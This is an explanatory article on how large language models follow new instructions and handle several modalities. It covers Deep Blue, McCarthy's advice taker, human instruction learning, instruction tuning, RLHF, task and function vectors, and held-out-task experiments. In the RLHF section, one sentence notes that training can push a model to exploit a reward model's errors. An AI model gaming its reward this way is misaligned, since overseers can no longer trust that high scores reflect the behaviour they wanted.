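# Instructability and Multimodal Generality in Large Language Models as Evidence of Broad Capability

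## What do instructability and multimodal generality mean?

Instructability is a system's ability to carry out a task from a description or a few examples given at the time of use, with no further training. Multimodal generality is the ability of one model to take in, combine and produce several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound, video and robot actions, across many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have both abilities to some extent. Some researchers regard the combination as evidence that these models are generally intelligent, while others think it shows only how widely developers have trained them.

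### Terms

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given some text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, which the program handles as numbers. To write a reply, the software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions.

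A prompt is the input that a user or the surrounding software gives a trained model. In-context learning means adapting to a task using the contents of the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task ("Translate this word into Welsh"). A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples, such as three English words with their Welsh translations, followed by a fourth English word for the model to translate. Many models also undergo instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on pairs of instructions and good responses.

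A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio, video or robot action. A model shows cross-modal consistency if it gives the same answer to a problem whether it receives it as text, image or sound. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

Other terms relate to testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A held-out task is one that researchers deliberately keep out of training to test generalisation. Contamination is the presence of test items, or of practice on the same kind of task, in a model's training data, and it can make a good score mean much less than it seems to. A harness is the software around a model that builds its prompts, stores its memory and passes on its actions, so a score often reflects both the model and the harness.

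The terms "general factor" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) matter for interpreting scores. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. AGI has several competing definitions, most of which require human-level ability across most cognitive tasks.

### Five kinds of generality, and a machine with none of them

In October 2023 the magazine Noema published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. The essay argues that "frontier models", the most advanced models of the day, were already general in five respects, including instructability and the handling of many modalities. It contrasts these models with programs built for a single purpose, such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess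 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Deep Blue is a useful comparison because its builders described it in detail. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a 30-processor computer combined with 480 special-purpose chess chips. The machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Each chip had a part that generated moves, a part that scored positions and a part that controlled the search. The move generator was an eight-by-eight array of logic corresponding to the chessboard. The machine compares on the five respects as follows.

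- Topics: Developers train frontier models on text about anything that people have discussed online. Deep Blue scored positions on some 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and every one of them concerned chess. It had no means of answering a question about where Kasparov was born.
- Tasks: A frontier model can summarise, translate, explain, write stories and answer customers' complaints. Deep Blue chose chess moves. It could not have played checkers on the same sixty-four squares, because its move-generating circuits embodied the rules of chess.
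- Modalities: The popular models of 2023 worked on text and images, and some systems also took in audio and video or drove robots. Nothing on Deep Blue's chips could have interpreted a photograph of a chessboard.
- Languages: Large models converse in dozens of languages and can translate even between pairs for which the training data hold no example translations. Deep Blue could not have explained a rook move in English or in Russian.
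- Instructability: A user can describe a new task to a frontier model, or demonstrate it, and the model attempts it. Nobody could have told Deep Blue that, for one game only, stalemate would count as a win.

The essay illustrates instructability with an invented word, "equiantonyms," which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. The task is to give examples, such as "more" and "less." Because the word is new, the model has to rely on the definition in the prompt, although the concepts (opposites, spelling and counting) are familiar.

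Deep Blue shows how much work it can take to change a system that cannot be instructed. After it lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, its builders wanted it to recognise things it had missed. A human player could have learned some of these from a conversation, but Deep Blue needed a new chip, because its builders could adjust the importance of existing features but could not add new ones to the hardware. The new chip raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and the builders chose several of the additions to address specific problems in the 1996 games.

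Topics, tasks, modalities and languages all describe how much a model covers, and in principle a developer could widen each by training on more material. Instructability concerns how a model acquires a task, which is why Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give it special weight. A system trained on a hundred tasks is still narrow by their standard, because engineers chose those tasks. On their account, in-context learning extends the range from what the training data contained to anything someone can describe.

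That last step is a strong claim, though the essay limits it to information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and whose results can be measured. This excludes most manual work and any task that people cannot agree how to score. Being able to describe a task to a model also doesn't guarantee that the model will do it well. The essay's conclusion that AGI has in its essentials arrived remains disputed.

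### The advice taker

Researchers have wanted a machine that people could instruct in sentences for nearly as long as they have studied artificial intelligence. John McCarthy proposed a program called the "advice taker" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and the proposal was published as *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). A progress report that McCarthy and Minsky wrote at MIT describes the advice taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, that is, with facts as well as orders.

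The advice taker was to store statements in a formal language, most likely part of the predicate calculus, a notation for saying which objects have which properties. It would draw immediate conclusions from these statements. Some would be further facts, and others would be orders, which the program would carry out. A user could improve its behaviour by telling it about its situation and what was wanted, with little or no knowledge of how the program worked.

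McCarthy wanted this because he thought machine learning was limited. Samuel's checkers program already improved with experience. It could adjust the weight it gave to various factors in a position, and it stored positions it had lost so that it could play differently the next time. But the programmer had anticipated these kinds of improvement. No learning scheme of the day could have discovered a principle as abstract as "the opposition", a strategic idea in checkers. McCarthy reasoned that a machine could hardly discover an abstraction it had no simple way of representing, and language was the only way he knew to express abstractions. He therefore held that for a program to learn something, it "must first be capable of being told it".

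He also distinguished describing from ordering. People mostly program a computer with a sequence of orders, but they instruct one another by describing a situation and adding a few orders about what they want. A procedure made of orders runs faster and doesn't require the machine to know anything already. With a description, the listener can combine it with what it already knows, the sequence of statements matters less, and the speaker needs to know less about the listener's state. A request to a chatbot usually mixes the two. For example, "The customer ordered two lamps and one arrived broken; write her an apology" describes a situation and then gives an order.

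Language models meet much of this specification, though by a route McCarthy thought unpromising. He counted "nerve nets", ancestors of the neural networks inside today's models, among the representations in which interesting behaviours are extremely rare and small useful changes have no simple form. He also meant to build a program that could take instruction first, and to have it learn from experience later. Language models learned from text first, and their capacity to take instruction grew out of that learning. They lack the logical procedure that was supposed to connect what the user says to what the advice taker does, so one has to test whether a model has followed an instruction.

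### How people learn from instructions

McCarthy wanted people to be able to instruct the advice taker with no more knowledge of its internal workings than they need to instruct a human. Humans are very easy to instruct. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (2014) gives the example of "tap your right foot whenever you see the symbol x on this page", which someone hearing it will most likely manage without practice.

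Psychologists call this rapid instructed task learning. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012), in *Rapid instructed task learning*, define it as learning a new rule or task quickly from instructions, typically on the first trial. They describe learning as a search through a space of possible tasks. Their example has sixteen possible pairings of a stimulus with a response. A learner who relies on trial and error may need sixteen attempts to find the right one. A teacher who rewards near misses can reduce that to six, and a learner who is told "point left when you see a hollow diamond" needs only one. Instructions save more attempts when the task is more abstract. A learner told to "lift the red items" gets the rule in four words, while one who sees only examples must rule out alternatives such as red clothes or red dotted things.

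This ability is hard to measure because a task stops being new once a person has done it. Experimenters therefore give each participant many different tasks and pool the first attempts. One team combined twelve simple rules into 64 tasks. In one task, participants read two words and pressed with the left index finger if both named something sweet or if neither did. According to Cole and colleagues, people in studies of this type answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time on the first trial. After months of training on the general procedure, macaque monkeys still needed 20 trials to reach that level on simple pairings of pictures and eye movements. The comparison is rough, since nobody gave the monkeys instructions in advance. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, carried out new spoken requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" a little over 70 per cent of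 the time, about as often as a child of two and a half.

Researchers who test language models face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A psychologist can be fairly sure that no participant has ever compared the sweetness of two words to decide which finger to press, but nobody can be as sure about what was in a model's hundreds of gigabytes of training text. This is why held-out tasks and contamination matter so much.

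The human skill also has limits. According to *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)* (2019), it appears mostly in fairly simple tasks that combine a few familiar elements in a new way. No set of instructions gives a beginner a professional's tennis backhand. People following instructions therefore also recombine what they already know, so a critic who objects that a language model only does this needs to say how far the model's recombination falls short of theirs.

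Brain injuries show that following instructions has separable parts. Cole and colleagues describe patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex who had normal language and seemed to understand and remember their instructions, but could not carry them out. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, describe the missing step as converting a rule from symbolic form into one that can guide action. By contrast, the patient H.M. could not store new rules in long-term memory, but he could still use instructions to perform a mirror-tracing task. This is loosely like in-context learning, where a model acts on the prompt but its weights do not change.

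Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, suggests that evolution did for people roughly what instruction tuning does for a language model. This position paper proposes tests of the evolutionary half of the comparison but does not run any.

### Ability, instruction and format

Discussions of general AI often do not distinguish between being able to do a task, doing it because someone asked, and doing it in whatever format it is presented.

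Deep Blue could play chess at the highest level, but this ability did not involve following instructions. The patients with prefrontal damage understood the request but did not act on it. Similarly, Kumar recounts that after pretraining alone, models such as GPT-3 could solve new tasks from a few examples or a suitable prompt, but could not follow arbitrary instructions until developers trained them further. A correct answer is thus weak evidence of instruction following, since the model might have produced it anyway. A better test is to change only the instruction. Suppose that a model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and a user tells it to swap the two labels. If the labels stay as they were, the model can judge reviews but is not following the instruction.

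Format varies independently of both. A speech-recognition program takes in sound but does only one job, while a text-only chatbot accepts thousands of different requests, all of them typed. People switch between formats so easily that they seldom notice, as when they assemble IKEA furniture from wordless diagrams. For a model, a sum typed as digits is a very different input from the same sum photographed on a blackboard or read aloud, and success with one does not guarantee success with the others. A model might therefore accept images without having much cross-modal consistency.

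The case for general intelligence depends on two questions. The first is empirical and asks how far, if at all, instructability and the handling of many modalities extend beyond the tasks and formats in a model's training data. The second is how to interpret such an extension, which might show a general ability or might be the product of a very large collection of separate skills.

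## How does a language model carry out an instruction it has never seen?

A language model carries out a new instruction by continuing a text that begins with that instruction. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to adapt to the task in the calculations it runs over the prompt. Developers prepare the model for this in several stages of training.

### The training stages

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", giving "Paris" a probability of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.69, and giving it 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the text. Nobody marks where one task ends and another begins, but the text includes glossaries,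 exam papers with answers and sentences followed by their translations. A model predicts these better if it can pick up a pattern from the preceding lines and continue it.

A pretrained model can still be a poor assistant. A question typed into it could easily be the first line of a list of questions, in which case the most probable continuation is another question.

Instruction tuning makes an answer the more probable continuation. For an instruction x and a good response y, which consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, developers train the model to minimise

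L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the pretraining loss again, computed on the response tokens only. The instruction appears as context in every term, but no term penalises the model for failing to predict the instruction itself, since users will supply that. If a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, L is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. According to Kumar, models tuned on a wide range of tasks have sometimes matched larger untuned models on tasks outside the tuning data, a result that comes from held-out-task experiments such as FLAN.

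Instruction tuning trains the model on one good answer to each instruction but gives it no information about which of its own answers are better than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies this information. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. People first wrote example answers for instruction tuning, then ranked several of the tuned model's outputs for the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each output a score r. Its loss for a pair of outputs was −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one output scores two points higher than another, for example, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 0.88. A reinforcement learning algorithm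 then adjusted the language model to produce outputs with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the tuned model. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model only approximates people's judgement, and training can push a language model towards outputs that exploit its errors. For some tasks, developers can use an automatic check instead. A program can compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this method with its R1 model in January 2025. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. Because the reward depends mainly on the final answer, training reinforces whatever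 working tends to lead to correct answers. Many instructions can't be checked this way, because no program can reliably determine, for example, whether an apology to a customer is tactful.

### In-context learning as inference about the task

It is puzzling that pretrained models can learn from examples in a prompt, because the pretraining loss doesn't explicitly train them to do so. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the ability comes from predicting long, coherent documents. To continue a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. In a collection of short biographies, for example, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference makes "Polish" the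 likely next word.

Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for the hidden property that the model has to infer. For a prompt with examples, the concept is in effect the task. With a finite number of candidate tasks, their formula is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

where Σ means a sum over all the candidates. The model's prediction is thus an average of what it would predict under each task, weighted by how probable that task is given the prompt. This weight is the task's posterior probability. Bayes' rule gives it as the task's prior probability (its probability before any examples) multiplied by the probability of the examples under that task, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1.

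The Noema essay's invented word "equiantonyms", meaning opposites with the same number of letters, can serve as an example. Suppose there are two candidate tasks. One is to give any opposite, with a prior of 0.9, and the other is to give an opposite of equal length, with a prior of 0.1. Suppose also that one in ten pairs of opposites happens to have equal lengths. A pair such as "give" and "take" is then ten times likelier under the equal-length task, because that task draws from a pool a tenth of the size. After this one demonstration, the posterior for the equal-length task is

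(0.1 × 10) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.53.

After a second such pair it is

(0.1 × 100) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 10 / 10.9 ≈ 0.92.

The model's prediction changes accordingly. Suppose the next word is "begin". Its usual opposite is "end", but "cease" is an opposite with the same number of letters. If "cease" has a probability of 0.1 under the any-opposite task and 0.9 under the equal-length task, its overall probability is 0.18 with no demonstrations, 0.52 with one and 0.83 with two, so the two demonstrations reverse the model's preference.

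Real prompts complicate this, because text that strings together facts about Einstein and Gandhi is unusual. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" would hardly ever follow "German". Xie and colleagues proved that, for documents generated by a certain simple statistical process, the model's predictions still approach the best possible as examples are added, as long as each example provides more information about the task than the odd jumps between examples obscure.

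Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. It did not rise in networks trained on text from a single concept, or in networks trained on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. The networks also failed on prompts generated from five new concepts. If large language models worked in the same way, following an instruction would amount to looking up a task in a very large catalogue. They suggested that a model might get past this limit by learning general operations, such as copying or reordering, and applying them to material it had never seen them applied to.

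Large language models probably do not literally compute posteriors. A Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example, weighted by the probability it gives to each possible example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this condition, so the formula probably describes them only approximately.

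### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the prompt and applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it uses the examples in the prompt to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs that it did not learn in pretraining. They separated the two by changing the labels in prompts for 16 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

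In one condition they assigned the labels at random, so that "The movie is great" might be labeled "negative". These examples still show that the task is to judge sentiment, but they don't reliably show which label goes with which review, so any success must come from recognition. In another condition the labels were numbers, letters or symbols, which the researchers reassigned for every prompt, and the prompt didn't describe the task. Here a model could succeed only by working out the mapping from the examples.

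Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples raised scores much. With arbitrary symbols as labels, scores rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model did not, and in the GPT-3 family the improvement was smaller on the harder task of judging the logical relation between two sentences. These models are several generations old, but the experiment shows that a good few-shot score can come either from recognizing a familiar task or from learning the task from the examples.

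An arithmetic example in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) shows a model moving from a familiar rule to one demonstrated in the prompt. The prompts contain an unfamiliar operator whose correct result is always one more than the ordinary sum, so 51(?)36 equals 88. With no examples, the model replied that it could not answer without knowing the rule. With more examples, it first used ordinary addition, which gives 87, and later switched to the rule in the prompt.

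It is debatable whether this counts as learning something new. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model given arbitrary symbols may be mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, such as "1" to "positive", which could be seen as an advanced form of task recognition. The arithmetic example can be interpreted the same way, since addition and adding one are both familiar. Still, task recognition and task learning develop differently. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

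### Task vectors and function vectors

Researchers have also looked for a representation of the task inside the model. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Every layer adds to it, partly through components called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Many researchers work from the hypothesis, set out in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), that a model first computes a representation of the task from the examples in the prompt and then applies it to the new input.

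If so, it should be possible to move the representation from one prompt to another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a hidden state from a prompt with examples and inserted it while the model processed a new input without examples. In the open model Pythia 12B, this raised accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation from 7 to 78 per cent, about the same as the 76 per cent reached with examples in the prompt. The inserted state, or task vector, was less effective than examples for naming a country's capital, with accuracy of 58 per cent compared with 82 per cent.

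Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated any task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for a given task. They call the sum a function vector.

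Adding a function vector to the hidden state of an input with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The tests included only inputs that the models got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed the sentence 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x in 0.3 per cent of cases without the vector and in 67.7 per cent with it.

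Function vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in the last layers. This suggests that a vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task itself, much as a function's name in a computer program calls code stored elsewhere. Adding several vectors together could also, to some extent, trigger a task that combined their separate tasks. Such a mechanism could help a model follow an instruction that combines familiar operations in a new way.

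*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the prompt. Experiments in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggest that task vectors and function vectors carry similar information, and that both work mainly when researchers extract them at the token that cues the answer, such as a colon. The function-vector method worked on Qwen3 models but failed on Gemma 3.

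### Inside familiar and new tasks

Recognition and learning also appear to involve different parts of the model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for each in models with 3 to 34 billion weights. When the possible labels are "positive" and "negative", one group of heads moves the hidden state towards the region associated with these labels and away from irrelevant words. Another group moves it within that region, towards the label that fits the new input.

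Yang and colleagues used this division to reinterpret induction heads, which many researchers had regarded as central to in-context learning. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came after them. On average, the top tenth of induction heads ranked around the top fifth of heads for recognition, but only around the top half for learning. Copying earlier labels therefore seems to help a model more with identifying the possible answers than with choosing between them.

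In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. In one experiment, each sequence recorded the rolls of a loaded die, and the model had to predict the next roll. In a model trained on three dice, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of three task vectors, one for each die, and the weights closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior. When they substituted other weights, the predictions shifted to match.

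They then added many rarer dice to the training data. With enough variety, the models also learned to predict well on dice that were not in the training data, apparently by encoding statistics of the rolls in the prompt. The hidden states for these new dice were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the common dice. Removing the part of the hidden state along the common dice's vectors eliminated more than all of the model's gain from the prompt on common dice, but only 12 per cent of its gain on new dice. Removing a separate part eliminated 96 per cent of the gain on new dice and 4 per cent of the gain on common dice.

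A single model can therefore contain both a catalogue of known tasks and a procedure for new ones, and the procedure depends on variety in training. This may be why the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on only five concepts failed on new concepts. The evidence for language is weaker than the evidence for dice. In 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights, Yan and colleagues found that prompts for familiar word tasks moved towards the corresponding task vectors as examples accumulated, while prompts that added an unnatural twist to the same tasks stayed nearly at right angles to them. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. The researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models, so this evidence is only correlational. Their account also failed for an artificial language of nested brackets, in which each prediction depends on the whole preceding sequence. They leave open which kinds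 of natural text allow a compact summary of the task.

### Descriptions and examples

Most of these experiments used examples, whereas people usually tell a chatbot what they want. The prompt "Map a country to its capital city", followed by "Egypt", should lead to the same answer as a list of countries and capitals ending in "Egypt". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether the two prompts also produce the same representation inside the model.

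The researchers extended the function-vector method to written instructions. For each of about 50 simple tasks, a large model wrote candidate instructions, and they kept those that worked best. For comparison, they used texts that gave no information about the task, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for a different task. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent on inputs that had no instructions or examples.

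The two vectors came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only 4 were shared in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights, and 7 in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion. In most models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone, although in some cases adding the same vector twice helped about as much. The influence of instructions was also spread more widely across heads, with each top head contributing less than its counterpart for examples.

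Davidson and colleagues conclude that descriptions and examples engage partly overlapping mechanisms and do not lead to a common representation that their method can detect, though they note that they cannot prove none exists. Their tasks had short answers and their models were small by current standards, but the result still makes it risky to assume that evidence about few-shot prompts also applies to written instructions.

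### What does instruction tuning add?

Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, yet it greatly changes a model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning, and obtained a capable general assistant.

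In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) trained models on responses alone, without the instructions. The models still followed instructions, though less well than models given ordinary instruction tuning. Models trained on narrow material, such as poems written on request, also answered a request for a recipe with a recipe. Hewitt and colleagues infer that pretraining already gives a model some mapping from instructions to responses, which quite simple changes can bring out.

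In a more recent test, Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the internal activations of the untuned versions. In three of the untuned models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the same vectors produced in the tuned ones. These models must already have been able to do the tasks and lacked only a reliable way of getting from the instruction to the task. This fits the view of Zhou and Hewitt and their colleagues, but in the Llama 3.2 models the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

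The same experiments count against the idea that tuning teaches only style. Instruction vectors were markedly more effective in tuned models, even on tasks where style matters little, such as naming the capital of Egypt. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released the model after each stage of training, the vectors became more effective after instruction tuning and again after preference tuning, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning creates an additional way of inferring the task from instructions, since it left the heads that respond to examples largely unchanged.

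*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2024) attributes abilities that seem to appear only in larger models to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. It suggests that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without explicit examples. The small overlap between attention heads would count against this account if it meant that instructions and examples rely on the same mechanisms. But tuning may still let a model draw on abilities it already has through partly separate mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues found some support for this, since the heads they identified with instructions were also fairly useful with examples, while the heads they identified with examples were less useful with instructions.

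Tuning can also make a model less flexible about what labels mean. Pan and colleagues cite other researchers' 2023 finding that instruction tuning strengthened models' reliance on the ordinary meanings of labels more than it improved their ability to learn new mappings. A tuned model might therefore follow most requests better but still have trouble when labels are swapped.

### Following one invented task

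In Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example, a user types the definition of "equiantonyms" and asks for some. None of the experiments above traced this prompt, so the following account of how a model gets from prompt to answer is a reconstruction from their results.

1. The software splits the prompt into tokens. It probably breaks "equiantonyms" into several pieces, while common words such as "give" and "take" are usually single tokens. The model receives a number for "give" and not the letters g, i, v and e, so it has to rely on what pretraining taught it about spelling.
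2. In the early and middle layers, attention heads carry information from the definition to later tokens. By the end of the prompt, the hidden state should contain something that favours opposites, similar to the vector that Todd and colleagues extracted. It also needs something that represents equal length.
3. The model produces a first word, for example "give". Both "take" and "receive" are now plausible opposites, and only the condition on length favours "take". If that condition has too little influence, the model may write "receive", or start with "hot" and continue with "cold".
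4. The software adds the pair to the text, and the model continues from there. A correct pair now works like a demonstration of the task. An incorrect one makes the ordinary task of listing opposites seem more likely, and further errors may follow.

A model that answered "hot" and "cold" would be doing a familiar task, naming opposites, instead of the one the user described, which requires opposites of equal length. A list of correct pairs would be better evidence that the model was following the user's definition, especially if the pairs changed when the user asked for opposites of unequal length.

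Later training stages can help the model count letters. Developers could use a program to count the letters in each word and reward the model for pairs of equal length, though they would need another check that the words were opposites. A model trained with rewards like these may also spell out "t-a-k-e" and count to four before it answers. This puts the letters into the text, where attention heads can use them directly.

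### What a prompt could compute in principle

Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation a computer can if the prompt specifies the computation and time and memory are unlimited. Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any such computation, constructed a different network for each one.

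The proof uses a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Its programs are lists of elementary instructions, such as moving one cell to the right, writing a symbol, or jumping to another line if the current cell contains a certain symbol. Any computable function has a program of this kind. Qiu and colleagues encode the program as a string of tokens and put it in the prompt with the input. They choose weights by hand so that the transformer finds the current line of the program, computes the contents of the current cell from the steps it has already written, and writes a token that records the next step. Each new token is added to the text, which serves as the computer's memory.

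For example, a program that adds one mark to a row of marks can move right until it reaches an empty cell, write a mark and stop. Given a row of three marks, the transformer would write three tokens for the moves and one for the new mark. With a different program in the prompt, the same transformer would do something else.

This is a good reply to anyone who says a transformer is in principle incapable of some computation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a similar point against critics who think neural networks cannot support general intelligence, noting that networks stacked in the right way can perform the same calculations as any computer program.

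The proof is much weaker evidence about the models people use. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training on text may never produce them. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, transformers of the same design learned from examples in the prompt after training on text from several concepts, but not after training on text from one. The prompts in the proof are also programs in a special code, so whoever writes the prompt has to find the right program for the task, whereas with a request in English the model has to do this itself.

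The proof also assumes that the model never makes a mistake, has room for as many steps as it needs, and can calculate more precisely as the text grows. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete a thousand steps without error only about 37 per cent of the time. Turing-completeness is also common among machines. The ordinary processors in Deep Blue could have run any program, given enough memory, but someone would still have had to write the program.

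## Does instruction following extend to tasks and instructions left out of training?

A good result on a held-out task means more when researchers also leave similar tasks out of training. Judging whether restaurant reviews are favourable is a mild test for a model that has learned to do the same with film reviews. The test is much harder if the tuning data contain no judgements of sentiment.

### Withholding whole kinds of task

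The experiments that established this design date from 2021 and 2022, and their models are long out of date. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its items into instructions. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. For each cluster, they tuned a model with 137 billion weights on the other clusters and then tested it on the withheld one. When two clusters were very similar, they withheld both, so the model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had not been tuned on that task or on recognising paraphrases.

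Given only an instruction and no examples, the tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 under the same condition on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. These counts use the instruction wording that worked best for FLAN on separate development data, which inflates FLAN's results somewhat. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so comparing FLAN with its own untuned version is more informative. FLAN did better than that version on most datasets. The exceptions were mostly tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where FLAN did better on only three of seven. The model had already practiced continuing text extensively in pretraining, so an instruction added little.

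Training on many tasks might have produced the gain even without instructions. To check, Wei and colleagues tuned one version of the model on inputs and outputs alone, and another on inputs labelled with the task and dataset names. Both did much worse than FLAN on the withheld tasks, so the instructions used in training contributed to the gain.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a single model, T0, on 39 datasets covering eight kinds of task and withheld four others: natural language inference, choosing the right completion for a passage, deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, and working out what a pronoun refers to. T0 has 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 withheld datasets. It also beat its untuned version on all 11.

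For each dataset, Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over many wordings of the instruction, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt that happened to work well. GPT-3 was more sensitive to wording. On one dataset of sentence pairs, it scored 58.8 per cent with one prompt but a median of about 53 per cent with nine others, which is close to guessing.

How new a withheld task is depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between tasks. T0's training data included paraphrase recognition, which Wei and colleagues excluded from training when they tested on natural language inference because they considered the two tasks too similar. Sanh and colleagues, who trained T0, grouped datasets mainly by format and acknowledged that this was an imperfect heuristic.

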